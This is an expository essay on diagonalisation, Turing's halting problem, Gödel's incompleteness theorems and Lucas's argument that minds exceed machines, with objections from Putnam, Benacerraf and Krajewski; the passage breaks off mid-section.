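# Whether intelligence can exceed any fixed recipe: diagonalisation, Gödel's theorems and the claim that there is only domain competence

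## What a fixed recipe is, and three claims about it

A family of theorems in mathematical logic and the theory of computation describes the limits of methods whose finite description is complete before any task arrives, such as computer programs or systems of axioms from which a program can derive theorems. For many kinds of such method, a mathematician can use the description to build a task on which the method fails. This construction is called *diagonalisation*. Its mathematics is settled, but its meaning for intelligence is not. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that the human mind exceeds every program. Others see a fundamental limit on machine intelligence. A third group holds that intelligence is a growing stock of skills in particular domains, with no single method behind them.

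### Where the question came from

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert and his assistants were looking for a method that would decide whether any given formula of basic logic is provable. Finding such a method was the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called it the main problem of mathematical logic and expected a solution. Hilbert also liked to say that every mathematical problem can be settled, either by an answer or by a proof that no answer is possible.

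Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*). The first shows that any consistent system of axioms with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor disproved. Five years later, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that the decision problem has no solution. Proving that no method exists requires an exact definition of a method. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) gave the definition that most logicians, including Gödel, found convincing.

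Turing returned to these results in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he asked whether machines can think. He discussed a "mathematical objection", according to which the theorems prove "a disability of machines to which the human intellect is not subject". He replied briefly that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. The objection is to *mechanism*, the view that some Turing machine could produce a human mind's output, or at least its mathematical output. In *Gödel's theorems* (1998), Detlefsen counts the case against mechanism among the best-known philosophical uses of Gödel's work.

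### Recipes, algorithms and Turing machines

A *recipe* is a method fixed in advance and described in finitely many words, such as long multiplication. Logicians have a stricter notion, the effective method, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. If carried out without error, it produces the result in a finite number of steps. A human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity. A textbook passage in *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* also rules out any step that tells the person to ask someone else what to do.

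The truth-table test meets all four conditions. It determines whether a formula such as "it is raining or it is not raining" is true whatever the facts. The clerk writes a row for every combination of true and false for the simple statements in the formula, then checks whether the formula is true in every row. One simple statement needs two rows, and thirty need more than a billion. No clerk would finish a table that long, but the test still counts as effective because the definition sets no limit on time or paper. All the theorems about diagonalisation likewise concern what a method could do with unlimited resources, which no real machine or person has.

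Turing replaced the clerk with an abstract machine. A *Turing machine* has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or marked with a symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol on that square determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example uses four states to print 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. In the first state the machine prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. The blank squares between the digits leave room for rough notes.

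An *algorithm*, in the exact sense, is a program for a Turing machine. Turing also showed how to write any such program as a single whole number, by giving each part of its table a code digit. The four-state machine becomes a number of 47 digits, beginning 3133253117. Because every program can be written as a number, mathematicians can list all programs in numerical order, and a machine can take any program as its input, including its own.

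The *universal machine* follows from the second fact. It is a single Turing machine that reads the description of any other from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. A laptop that can run both a chess program and a payroll program is a familiar approximation. The machine is called universal because it can run every program, which doesn't mean it can succeed at every task.

The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that the exact notion captures the informal one, so that some Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by an effective method. If a clerk can extract square roots by rote, for example, a Turing machine can too. Because "effective method" is an informal notion, the thesis is not open to ordinary mathematical proof, and the logician Emil Post called it a working hypothesis in need of continual verification. The evidence for it is still strong. Church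 had arrived at two quite different definitions, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions as Turing's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that "computation" in 1936 meant the work of human clerks who followed rules, and that the thesis concerns only that work. Readers often take the thesis to claim more, but accepting it leaves open whether a mathematician who is free to use insight does anything that a Turing machine could not do.

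### Procedures that finish and procedures that may not

A *total procedure* is an algorithm that gives an answer on every input, such as one that doubles a number. A *partial procedure* may run forever on some inputs. An example is "given a number, try 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until you find one whose square is the given number", which stops at 3 when given 9 but never stops when given 10. This is easy to fix by adding an instruction to give up once the squares exceed the given number, but the fix works only because we know in advance that no larger number can succeed.

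*Artificial but Not Intelligent* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2023) correspondingly defines a total function as one that has a value for every natural number. Turing drew a closely related distinction in his 1936 paper. He called a machine circle-free if it goes on printing digits for ever, and circular if it prints only finitely many. A circle-free machine supplies a digit for every position in the sequence, so it amounts to a total procedure from positions to digits. Turing proved that no general process can determine from a machine's number whether the machine is circle-free. So even with a complete list of programs, we may have no method for picking out the ones that always give an answer.

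### Formal systems

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, some axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms about zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A formal system's axioms and rules are exact enough for a program to check whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof. A program can therefore eventually print every theorem by going through all finite sequences of formulas in a fixed order and printing the last line of each one that is a proof. A formal system is thus in effect a recipe for producing mathematical statements, which connects Gödel's subject with Turing's.

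To find out whether the system proves a statement, one can watch the list for it. If the statement is a theorem, it will eventually appear, but if it is not, the wait may go on for ever, so this search is only a partial procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a *complete* system as one that proves, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation. In such a system one could watch for both, and one of them would have to appear. Gödel's first theorem rules out this method for arithmetic.

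A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. This is easy to confuse with being *sound*, which means proving only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system with the ordinary rules of logic and the single axiom "there are exactly three numbers" is consistent, but its axiom is false. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything and is useless as a guide to what is true. Arguments that compare minds with formal systems sometimes assume consistency and sometimes soundness, which is a much stronger assumption.

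### The size of a recipe

Recipes also differ in length. A standard measure of how much recipe an object needs, such as a string of digits, is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, since a few lines of program print it. For a string of a million digits from coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string itself.

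There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 binary programs of fewer than n digits, so at least one string of each length cannot be produced by a program shorter than itself. The same count shows that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter. The length of a string's shortest program depends on which universal machine runs it, but switching from one machine to another changes that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

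### Three claims

With these terms in hand one can separate three claims that often travel together.

The *diagonal claim* is that every recipe of a given kind fails at least one task. Whether it is true depends on the kind of recipe and the kind of task. The claim is false for testing whether a formula of propositional logic is true whatever the facts, because the truth-table test never fails. For other kinds it is a theorem. *An Effective Procedure for Computing "Uncomputable" Functions* (2013) gives one instance, in which a computation starts from the number of any total procedure that lists only total procedures and yields a total procedure missing from the list.

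The *transcendence claim* is that, for any fixed recipe, a general reasoner can find a task the recipe fails at and succeed at it, so the reasoner is not itself a fixed recipe. People who use Gödel's theorems to argue against mechanism make this claim, usually about human mathematicians.

The *no-recipe claim* is that no single method underlies intelligence, and that there are only competences in particular domains. Its proponents note that skill at chess does little to improve a person's cooking, and they doubt that anything general underlies both.

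None of the three claims implies another on its own. The diagonal claim alone does not show that anyone can do better than the recipe. That conclusion also requires the premise that some reasoner can find the task the recipe fails and get it right, and can do so for every recipe, including any that might describe the reasoner. The diagonal claim also does not show that intelligence has no single method behind it, because a method can fail at some tasks and still produce everything we call intelligent.

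The transcendence claim takes the diagonal claim as its first step, but its conclusion can hold without that step. If someone answers an endless series of questions by tossing a coin, then with probability one no program's output will match the answers. This tells us nothing about whether programs fail at anything. The transcendence claim and the no-recipe claim are nearly opposed in spirit. The transcendence claim requires a *general* reasoner, someone able to take on any recipe, but according to the no-recipe claim there is no such generality. Someone who believes in a single faculty of mathematical insight, beyond all computation, could accept the transcendence claim and reject the no-recipe claim.

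Conversely, suppose that a person's intelligence consists of ten thousand separate skills, each of them a program. One larger program can contain them all, along with a rule for choosing among them, and that program is also a recipe in the exact sense. Turing's human clerk already works this way, receiving a new book of rules with each new job, and a universal machine can store all the books. To conclude from domain competences that mechanism fails, one would also have to assume that the stock of skills grows in a way that no finite rule captures. If "a single method" instead means something more unified than a finite description, the no-recipe claim is no longer about recipes in the sense the theorems use.

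An endless supply of skills may not be enough to show that intelligence can exceed any fixed recipe. The Alignment Forum notes *an advent of thought* treat understanding thinking as an inexhaustible task. One critic accepted that there are endlessly many mathematical concepts to learn and endlessly many strategies for thinking about them, but still disagreed with the notes, arguing that one finite learning algorithm might find them all.

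### Two orders of words

Much confusion in this debate comes from the order of the phrases "for every" and "there is". Suppose a hotel has ten rooms and ten keys, and each key opens a different door. For every key there is a lock that it does not open, so the hotel has no master key. It does not follow that there is a lock that every key fails to open, and in this hotel there is none, because each door has its own key.

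In logical notation, with r for recipes and t for tasks, the first pattern is ∀r ∃t (r fails t), and the second is ∃t ∀r (r fails t). The second implies the first, but the hotel example shows that the converse is false. The diagonal claim, that there is no master key, has the first pattern.

If a task is a single yes-or-no question with a correct answer, the second pattern is always false. One program prints "yes" and stops, another prints "no" and stops, and one of the two is right. So a recipe that succeeds exists, even though we may not know which one it is. Turing made the related point in 1950 that one machine may well answer a question that another fails to answer correctly.

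The second pattern can hold when "task" means a whole problem with infinitely many cases. Telling circle-free machines from circular ones is such a problem, and every recipe fails it. But each recipe fails on particular cases, and another recipe may get those cases right. A writer who moves from "no program solves this problem" to "here is a question that no program can answer" has changed the meaning of "task" from a whole problem to a single case.

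The same mistake is possible with reasoners in place of tasks, if we confuse "for every recipe there is some person who outdoes it" with "there is some person who outdoes every recipe". The transcendence claim requires the second statement. A person who outdid every recipe could not be a recipe, because no recipe outdoes itself. The first statement would be true even if every person were a recipe, as long as each recipe had a better one. Turing drew this distinction when he wrote that a human success over one machine involves "no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines".

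## How diagonalisation finds a task that a recipe fails

A table with three rows is enough to show the construction behind the diagonal claim. Each row is a total procedure, and each column is an input.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(x) = x | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| f₁(x) = x² | 0 | **1** | 4 |
| f₂(x) = 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| new function | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The diagonal entries in the first three rows are f₀(0) = 0, f₁(1) = 1 and f₂(2) = 7. Adding one to each gives 1, 2 and 8. A function with these values at inputs 0, 1 and 2 differs from f₀ at input 0, from f₁ at input 1 and from f₂ at input 2, so it is none of the three. Changing each diagonal value in any other way would also work.

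There are easier ways to find a fourth function when the table has only three rows, but this method also works on an endless list. Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. His argument applies to any list, however arbitrary, and it gives results about recipes when a program produces the table.

### Why no program lists exactly the total procedures

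Suppose a program produces an endless list f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on of total procedures on whole numbers. Given i and x, it returns fᵢ(x). Now define

g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1.

We can compute g(5) by running the listing program with i = 5 and x = 5 and adding one to the result. Every procedure on the list gives an answer on every input, so g does too, which makes g another total procedure. But g is not on the list. If it were number k, g(k) would equal fₖ(k), whereas by definition g(k) is fₖ(k) + 1.

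*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents it as an elementary fact of computability theory that no computable list contains all the total computable functions and nothing else. A program can list all the total computable functions if it may include partial ones, because it can list every program. It can also list only total functions if it may leave some out.

Turing's result about circle-free machines follows by the same reasoning. If a program could determine from any procedure's number whether the procedure is total, a second program could go through all the numbers and print only those of the total procedures. No program can print that list, so the first program cannot exist.

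If every program in a programming language is certain to finish, and the language can copy a number and add one, then nobody can write an interpreter for the language in the language itself. The interpreter takes any program in the language together with an input and returns the result, so it always finishes too. But if it could be written in the language, g would also be a program in the language, which is impossible.

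### A real escape: the Ackermann function

The primitive recursive functions are a large class of total procedures that a program can list. The class starts with zero and the operation of adding one. Mathematicians build the rest by substituting functions into one another and by using rules that calculate the value at n + 1 from the value at n. A memoir of the American logician Stephen Kleene in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1998) gives multiplication as an example: m · 1 = m, and m · (n + 1) = mn + m. A program can compute any primitive recursive function using only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. The class includes powers, factorials and tests for prime numbers.

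A program can list the primitive recursive definitions, so the function g for that list is computable but not primitive recursive. When a logician on a mailing list wanted an example that did not come from a diagonal construction, Enderton (2003, *Recursive but not p.r. computable functions*) advised him to diagonalise anyway, because the ease of doing so is the "real" reason the primitive recursive functions cannot include every calculable function.

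The best-known example does not look like a diagonal construction at first. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalls that Hilbert used it in 1926 and that Ackermann published the proof in 1928 that it is not primitive recursive. A later and simpler version has three rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Each value of m gives one row of a table. Row 0 adds one to n, row 1 adds two, row 2 gives 2n + 3, and row 3 gives 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. The diagonal begins 1, 3, 7, 61, and the next entry, A(4, 4), has more digits than anyone could write down.

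The proof uses the fact that, for every primitive recursive function, some row of this table is larger at every input. If the diagonal function A(n, n) were primitive recursive, some row m would be larger than it at every input, including m. Then A(m, m) would be larger than itself, which is impossible. This is the same diagonal step as before, with "larger than" in place of "different from".

The three rules do go beyond the primitive recursive functions, but they are themselves a short program, so a machine can follow them too. Any program whose running time stays below some primitive recursive bound computes a primitive recursive function, and a program that exceeds every such bound will run too long for any physical computer to finish on all but the smallest inputs. Someone restricted to primitive recursive functions would therefore fail at a definite task, but would rarely notice in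 practice.

### The halting problem

A table can also record facts about programs, with a row for each program, a column for each input, and "halts" or "runs for ever" as each entry. The *halting problem* is to find a total procedure that gives the correct entry for every program and input. Turing's 1936 proof was about circle-free machines, and later logicians recast it in this form.

Suppose someone offers a checker, H, for this purpose. With H as a component, we can write a program D that takes a program's number p and follows three steps:

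1. Run H on the question whether program p halts on input p.
2. If H outputs "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs for ever", stop.

D is a program, so it has a number, d. When D runs on d, it loops if H outputs "halts" for this case and stops if H outputs "runs for ever", so H is wrong either way. H can avoid an error only by giving no answer. The construction works on any checker, so no total procedure solves the halting problem.

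If the checker H never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none, it cannot give one for D on d. D therefore waits forever at its first step and does not halt on d. We have worked out the correct answer to a question that H fails to answer, and the arguments against mechanism that use Gödel sentences have the same structure.

But this success depends on assuming that H never errs. Without that assumption, D might halt, and someone who has only the code of H may be unable to find out whether it does. Some programs also get this case right, such as a copy of H with this one answer stored in it.

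### Where the method stops

Diagonalisation no longer produces a function outside the list if the list also includes partial procedures, which may never halt on some inputs. Let φₓ be the function that program x computes, where all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A universal machine can run any program, so we can write a program G that runs program x on input x and adds one to the result. If the earlier argument still worked, the function G computes would be missing from the list, but the list covers every program, including G.

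G is on the list, say at number e. On input e, G runs program e on input e, which is G itself on the same input. The first run can't add one until the second run returns a result, but the second run waits for a third, and so on without end. No number satisfies φₑ(e) = φₑ(e) + 1, but there is no contradiction because φₑ(e) has no value. As Sterkenburg explains, undefined values block the diagonal argument, and the partial computable functions do have a computable list and a universal function.

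A machine in Turing's 1936 proof gets stuck in much the same way. It is supposed to build a diagonal sequence by going through the machines in order of their numbers. When it reaches its own number, its instructions amount to copying a digit of its own output that it has not yet computed.

Setting G to 0 whenever program x fails to halt on input x gives it a value at every input. No program computes this repaired function, because on input x it gives 0 where program x gives no answer, and otherwise gives program x's answer plus one. Working out its values requires knowing which programs halt on their own numbers. That is a case of the halting problem, which no clerk with a rule book can solve either if the Church–Turing thesis is true.

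### Kleene's failed attempt

Kleene ran into this obstacle as Church's student at Princeton. Church had invented a notation for functions, the lambda calculus, in which fixed rules rewrite one formula into another. A function is *lambda-definable* if some formula, applied to any input, can be rewritten in finitely many steps as the function's value for that input.

During 1932 Kleene found formulas for one function after another. Even a formula for subtracting one from a number was difficult to find. Kleene recalls that the solution came to him in a dentist's office, and that Church had just about convinced himself that no such formula existed. Kleene also found a formula that searches the numbers in order for the first one with a given property. He called part of it a "perpetual motion function", because the search never ends if no number has the property.

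Church then proposed that the lambda-definable functions are all the functions that anyone can calculate by an effective method. Kleene tried to disprove this by diagonalising. He was looking for a function that a clerk could calculate but no lambda formula defines, just as g is calculable but not primitive recursive. He quickly realised that "the diagonalization cannot be done effectively" and "became overnight a supporter of the thesis". A program can list the formulas, but some of them define only partial functions, and no effective method picks out those that define total functions.

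His failure is weaker evidence than his overnight conversion suggests. If a class contains every calculable function, no effective diagonal step can lead out of it, but a class can have this property and still contain almost nothing. An example is the class whose only member is a procedure that never gives an answer. Its diagonal procedure never gives an answer either, so it already belongs to the class.

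Kleene had other evidence, since he had managed to define the calculable functions that he and Church kept thinking of. But Gödel regarded the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a 1935 letter from Church to Kleene.

### Webb's dilemma

In *Mechanism, Mentalism and Metamathematics*, the philosopher Judson Webb (1980) uses this kind of failure to defend mechanism. He describes the Church–Turing thesis as mechanism's main bastion and Gödel's work as "perhaps the best thing that ever happened to both mechanism and formalism". Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, quotes Webb's dilemma for opponents of mechanism, which is that a machine can simulate their constructions as soon as these become "effective enough to be sure of".

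If the diagonal step is effective, as it is for g, a Turing machine can perform it, so a person who performs it has shown no ability that machines lack. If the step is not effective, as with the repaired version of G, no machine can perform it, but the construction gives no evidence that people can, because it defines a function without supplying any way to work out its values. Krajewski finds an early version of the argument about effective steps in Emil Post, who held in 1924 that a machine can take over any process of which we can be "completely conscious".

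The philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism, tried to avoid both alternatives. He distinguished an exact version of his argument, which a machine could carry out, from a looser style of reasoning that an intelligent mind can apply but nobody can fully specify. Krajewski replies that using Gödel's theorem is a definite mathematical step, not an informal one. If the looser style goes beyond any algorithm, Lucas has assumed the ability he set out to prove. This is a good reply to Lucas's argument as a proof, but it does not show that people lack the ability, and Krajewski says he is not claiming that the mechanist is right.

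The part of Webb's dilemma most open to challenge is the phrase "effective enough to be sure of", which ties certainty to effectiveness. The Church–Turing thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, concerns only effective computation, so it does not cover certainty that a person might reach by insight. Someone who believes in such insight can reject Webb's two alternatives, but then needs independent evidence for the insight, which diagonalisation does not supply. An example would be a problem with no computable solution on which people are reliably right. A finite record of correct answers would not be enough, because a program can store any finite record.

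### Patching a recipe

If a recipe misses a case, its designer can add the case, but the patched recipe will miss another. Suppose the new function becomes the fourth row of the table at the start, with the value 0 from input 3 onwards, so that the row begins 1, 2, 8, 0. The diagonal is now 0, 1, 7, 0, and adding one to each value gives 1, 2, 8, 1. This function still differs from each of the first three rows, and it differs from the fourth at input 3, so it is missing from the patched list.

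The same happens with an endless list. If we put g at the front and move every other procedure down one place, the new diagonal function has the value g(0) + 1 at input 0 and fₓ(x + 1) + 1 at input x + 1. It is again total and computable, and it is not on the new list.

The Ackermann function, which uses recursion on two variables at once, gives an example of this regress. If we add that form of recursion to the primitive recursive functions, the class includes the Ackermann function, but recursion on three variables then produces a function outside that class. Kleene credits Rózsa Péter with developing this hierarchy of double recursive functions, triple recursive functions and so on, in papers from 1932 onwards.

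Adding all the patches at once still leaves a function missing. A program can generate the first missing function, then the one missing after that patch, and so on for ever, and can merge these with the original list by alternating between the two. The merged list is still computable and contains only total procedures, so diagonalisation produces a function that it lacks. Krajewski describes the corresponding exchange between Lucas and a mechanist, in which the mechanist adds each missed statement to the machine and Lucas finds another. How far a machine can carry this repetition by itself is a separate question, but the procedure for finding a machine's weak point is itself an algorithm, and Krajewski points out that it can take its own number as input and produce its own weak point.

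Diagonalisation also applies to machines more powerful than any Turing machine. Suppose we give a machine an *oracle*, an imaginary component that correctly answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts. The machine can now compute the repaired version of G. But machines with this oracle have their own halting problem, and if we rebuild D with the oracle inside it, the earlier proof shows that none of them can solve it. Sterkenburg finds that diagonalisation also applies to methods that predict sequences, at every higher level of a standard hierarchy of computability. A mind that could always tell whether an ordinary program halts would therefore exceed every Turing machine, but if it had no further power, it would still fail at the halting problem for machines with the oracle.

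## Gödel's theorems and the argument that a mind exceeds every formal system

Gödel used diagonalisation to construct, for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, a true arithmetical sentence that the system does not prove. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that because a person can see that this sentence is true, no machine can be a complete model of the mind. Whether he was right depends largely on how much of Gödel's reasoning can be carried out inside the formal system.

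### How arithmetic can describe proofs

Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. Its formulas are strings of symbols, so giving each symbol a code digit turns a formula into one long number, its *Gödel number*. Turing later turned programs into numbers in much the same way. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it becomes a finite list of numbers.

The language of arithmetic has no symbol for lists. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Batzoglou, 2021) explains how Gödel used remainders to store them as pairs of numbers. For example, the numbers 28 and 4 store the list 3, 1. Multiplying 4 by 1 and by 2, then adding 1 to each result, gives 5 and 9. Dividing 28 by 5 leaves 3, and dividing it by 9 leaves 1. Every finite list has a pair of numbers that stores it in this way. Remainders can be defined with addition and multiplication, so arithmetic can express statements about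 lists of any length, including lists that code proofs.

This coding turns proof-checking into a calculation with whole numbers. Gödel found an arithmetical formula, Proof(n, m), which means that n codes a proof in T of the formula with number m. For any particular n and m, T proves Proof(n, m) if it is true and its negation if it is false. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf calls this possibly the most startling and difficult step.

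### The first theorem

The next step, diagonalisation, uses a table with a row for each formula that has one variable, x, and a column for each number that could replace x. Each diagonal entry is the sentence that results from putting a formula's own number into it. Let F(x) be the formula "no number codes a proof of the sentence that results from putting x into formula number x". F also has a Gödel number, say d.

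Putting d into F gives a sentence U, called T's *Gödel sentence*. U means that no number codes a proof of the sentence that results from putting d into formula number d. Formula number d is F, so that sentence is U itself. U is an ordinary statement about whole numbers, and it is true exactly when T does not prove it.

Suppose T proves U. Then some number codes the proof, and T can prove this by calculation. T therefore also proves the negation of U, which states that some number codes a proof of U, and so T is inconsistent. Hence if T is consistent, it does not prove U, and U is true.

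Ruling out a proof of U's negation takes a stronger assumption than consistency. If T is consistent, no number codes a proof of U, and T can prove this for each number individually. If T also proved U's negation, it would prove that some number codes a proof of U. Logicians call such a system *omega-inconsistent*. It need not contain a contradiction, because no single theorem excludes all the numbers at once. Gödel therefore assumed that T is omega-consistent. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, notes that J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence that T can neither prove nor disprove as long as T is consistent.

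### The second theorem

The argument for "if T is consistent, then U is true" uses only elementary reasoning about finite lists of symbols. With proofs coded as numbers, this reasoning becomes a proof inside T. Let Con(T) be the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1. T then proves

Con(T) → U.

If T also proved Con(T), it would prove U in one more step, and by the first theorem it would be inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

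The second theorem allows a proof that T is consistent, but the proof must use something that T lacks. Gerhard Gentzen proved elementary arithmetic consistent by using a form of induction that goes beyond the one in Peano arithmetic. A different machine, whose axioms include Gentzen's principle, can give the same proof.

The conditional Con(T) → U matters most for the argument about minds. A mathematician who understands Gödel's proof knows that U is true if T is consistent, but T proves the same conditional. To go further than T and conclude U, the mathematician must also know that T is consistent.

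### Lucas's argument

Lucas presented his argument in Oxford in 1959 and published it two years later. It has these steps:

1. If mechanism is true, some particular machine can produce as true exactly the arithmetical sentences that I can.
2. Whatever that machine can produce is a theorem of some formal system T.
3. T is consistent and includes elementary arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, T does not prove its Gödel sentence U, so the machine cannot produce U as true.
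5. I can see that U is true.
6. The machine is therefore not equivalent to me. The same reasoning works for any machine, so mechanism is false.

Lucas compares this to a game in which the mechanist moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas then points to something it cannot do. The mechanist may change the machine and try again, but has to name a definite one each time. Lucas accepts that some other machine can produce U, but that was not the machine the mechanist claimed he was. He also grants that machines may be better than people in nearly every respect, because he aims to prove that minds differ from machines, not that they are superior. This reasoning is sound, since a person who outdid every machine could not be a machine.

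According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the argument, if successful, would refute the view that people could in principle build a machine with human cognitive abilities. Lucas, however, thought that a sufficiently complicated construction might come to have a mind of its own, but he would not call it a machine, because nobody could explain its behaviour through the operation of its parts.

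### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had drawn a weaker conclusion in his Gibbs lecture of 1951. As the logician Roman Kossak puts it, either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind or "there are absolutely undecidable problems". An absolutely undecidable problem is one that human mathematicians could never settle by proof, however long they worked and whatever new axioms they accepted.

Suppose some formal system proves exactly the arithmetical truths that human mathematicians could ever establish. Its Gödel sentence is then true, but they could never establish it. They could not establish its negation either, because it is false. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there is some arithmetical question it cannot solve. Hilbert believed there is no such question, and if he was right, the mind is not equivalent to any machine.

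Lucas needs to rule out the possibility that people are machines and that there are questions they cannot solve. Gödel's disjunction leaves that possibility open, and Krajewski counts Gödel himself among the logicians who held that the theorems alone do not refute mechanism. Cheng notes that logicians have since proved precise versions of the disjunction, and that most philosophers and logicians find Lucas's argument unconvincing but disagree about where it goes wrong.

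### From machines to formal systems

Lucas's second step, which equates a machine's output with the theorems of a formal system, is fairly secure. Benacerraf confirms that for every Turing machine that prints theorems, there is a formal system with exactly those theorems. Lucas also allows the machine to make random choices, as long as each option is a valid step, because the formal system then covers everything the machine might print. Machines that withdraw earlier answers raise a separate difficulty.

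Benacerraf is less happy with the phrase "produce as true". He imagines a machine called Maud that cannot formally prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas cannot derive that sentence from Maud's axioms either, but he has an informal argument for it. Benacerraf sees nothing in Gödel's theorems to stop Maud from giving a similar argument without counting the result as a proof.

*Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003), a reply first published in 1968, answers that Maud's program governs her informal reasoning as much as her proofs. Some larger formal system therefore covers everything she produces, and that system has a Gödel sentence too. This is correct, but it makes Lucas's task harder, because he now has to know that all of Maud's convictions are consistent with one another, not just the theorems she derives from a list of axioms.

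### Putnam on knowing that the system is consistent

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to Lucas's claim to see that U is true, and Lucas reports the objection fairly. Gödel's theorem lets me see that if T is consistent, then U is true. According to Putnam, it doesn't follow that if T is consistent, I can see that U is true, because T may be consistent without my knowing it. Similarly, someone who has read the lottery results knows that if her ticket is number 4071, she has won. But she may have that ticket and not know that she has won, because she hasn't checked the number.

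Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the gap may seem small there, but a system that yielded everything a mathematician could ever prove might be vast and unfamiliar. Lucas admits that there is no general recipe for consistency proofs, so he gets the premise that T is consistent from the mechanist. Anyone who claims that T is equivalent to Lucas has to grant this premise, since an inconsistent system would be no model of him. He also asks the mechanist whether T proves U. If it does, T is inconsistent and so not equivalent to him. If it does not, T is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and he can assert U.

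He adds that he does not need an opponent. He supposes that he is T, infers that T is consistent and concludes that U is true. He says that he is entitled to use an assumption while he is making it.

Lucas can assume that he is consistent and equivalent to T, but his conclusion that U is true then holds only under that assumption. Similarly, a woman with a lottery ticket can suppose that it is number 4071, the winning number, and conclude on that supposition that she has won, but she still doesn't know that she has. Lucas knows outright only that if he is consistent and equivalent to T, then U is true, and Gödel's theorems don't prevent a machine from establishing that conditional.

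Treating the mechanist's word as information does not help Lucas either. If we give the machine the same information as an extra axiom, it can derive U too. Lucas would call the result a different machine, but he has also learned something new, so the machine that was supposed to match him before he heard the mechanist need not match him afterwards.

A program can take any machine's number and write down the Gödel sentence of the corresponding system. If the system is inconsistent, that sentence is false, because the system proves every sentence, including that one. So someone who asserts the Gödel sentence of every machine will assert some falsehoods. Cheng gives a proof that no program can pick out the consistent machines.

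Krajewski proved that if a program plays Lucas's part, supplying for every consistent machine a sentence that the machine does not produce, then the sentences it supplies are together inconsistent. The proof, as Cheng presents it, is another diagonal argument. Some machine, number k, produces exactly the sentences that the program supplies. If these sentences were consistent, the program would have to supply one that machine k does not produce, but machine k produces them all.

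A player who follows an effective method in Lucas's game will contradict himself. To avoid this, Lucas would already need the non-algorithmic judgement whose existence he set out to prove.

### Whether people are consistent

Lucas's third step assumes that a system equivalent to him would be consistent. Putnam suggested that human beings might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replies that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine, and that people withdraw them once they notice. An inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas Lucas says that a person who would assert anything has "lost his mind".

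Lucas also considers an inconsistent machine with a rule to hide its inconsistency. Whenever it has proofs of both a statement and its negation, it keeps the shorter proof and rejects the longer. He objects that this machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another only to avoid a contradiction, which he calls special pleading. Avoiding special pleading is a reasonable standard for argument, but whether people always meet it is an empirical question.

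A larger weakness of the reply about mistakes is that people can reject some statements and still hold beliefs that imply a contradiction, as long as nobody has derived it. Early set theory treated any describable collection as a set, and mathematicians used it in good faith until they found it was inconsistent. Lucas mentions this case and answers that we would repair any inconsistency we found. But being willing to repair contradictions later does not ensure that our present beliefs are consistent.

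Lucas's later statements are more guarded. *This Gödel is killing me* replies to Hutton, who argued from probabilities that a mind might hold inconsistent beliefs. In it, Lucas allows that we may not be entitled to assert our own consistency, though not for Hutton's reasons. In his reply to Benacerraf, he describes belief in one's own consistency as partly a decision and as "an act of faith". He is right that it is hard to reason without some such faith. But his argument requires him to *see* that U is true, and if he accepts his consistency on faith, he can only accept U on faith too.

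### Benacerraf on being a machine without knowing which

Benacerraf tried to build the best version of Lucas's argument that he could. He uses "prove" in a sense in which whatever I can prove is true, and considers everything that follows logically from what I can prove. Call this my output. He then supposes that there is a machine W that meets three conditions:

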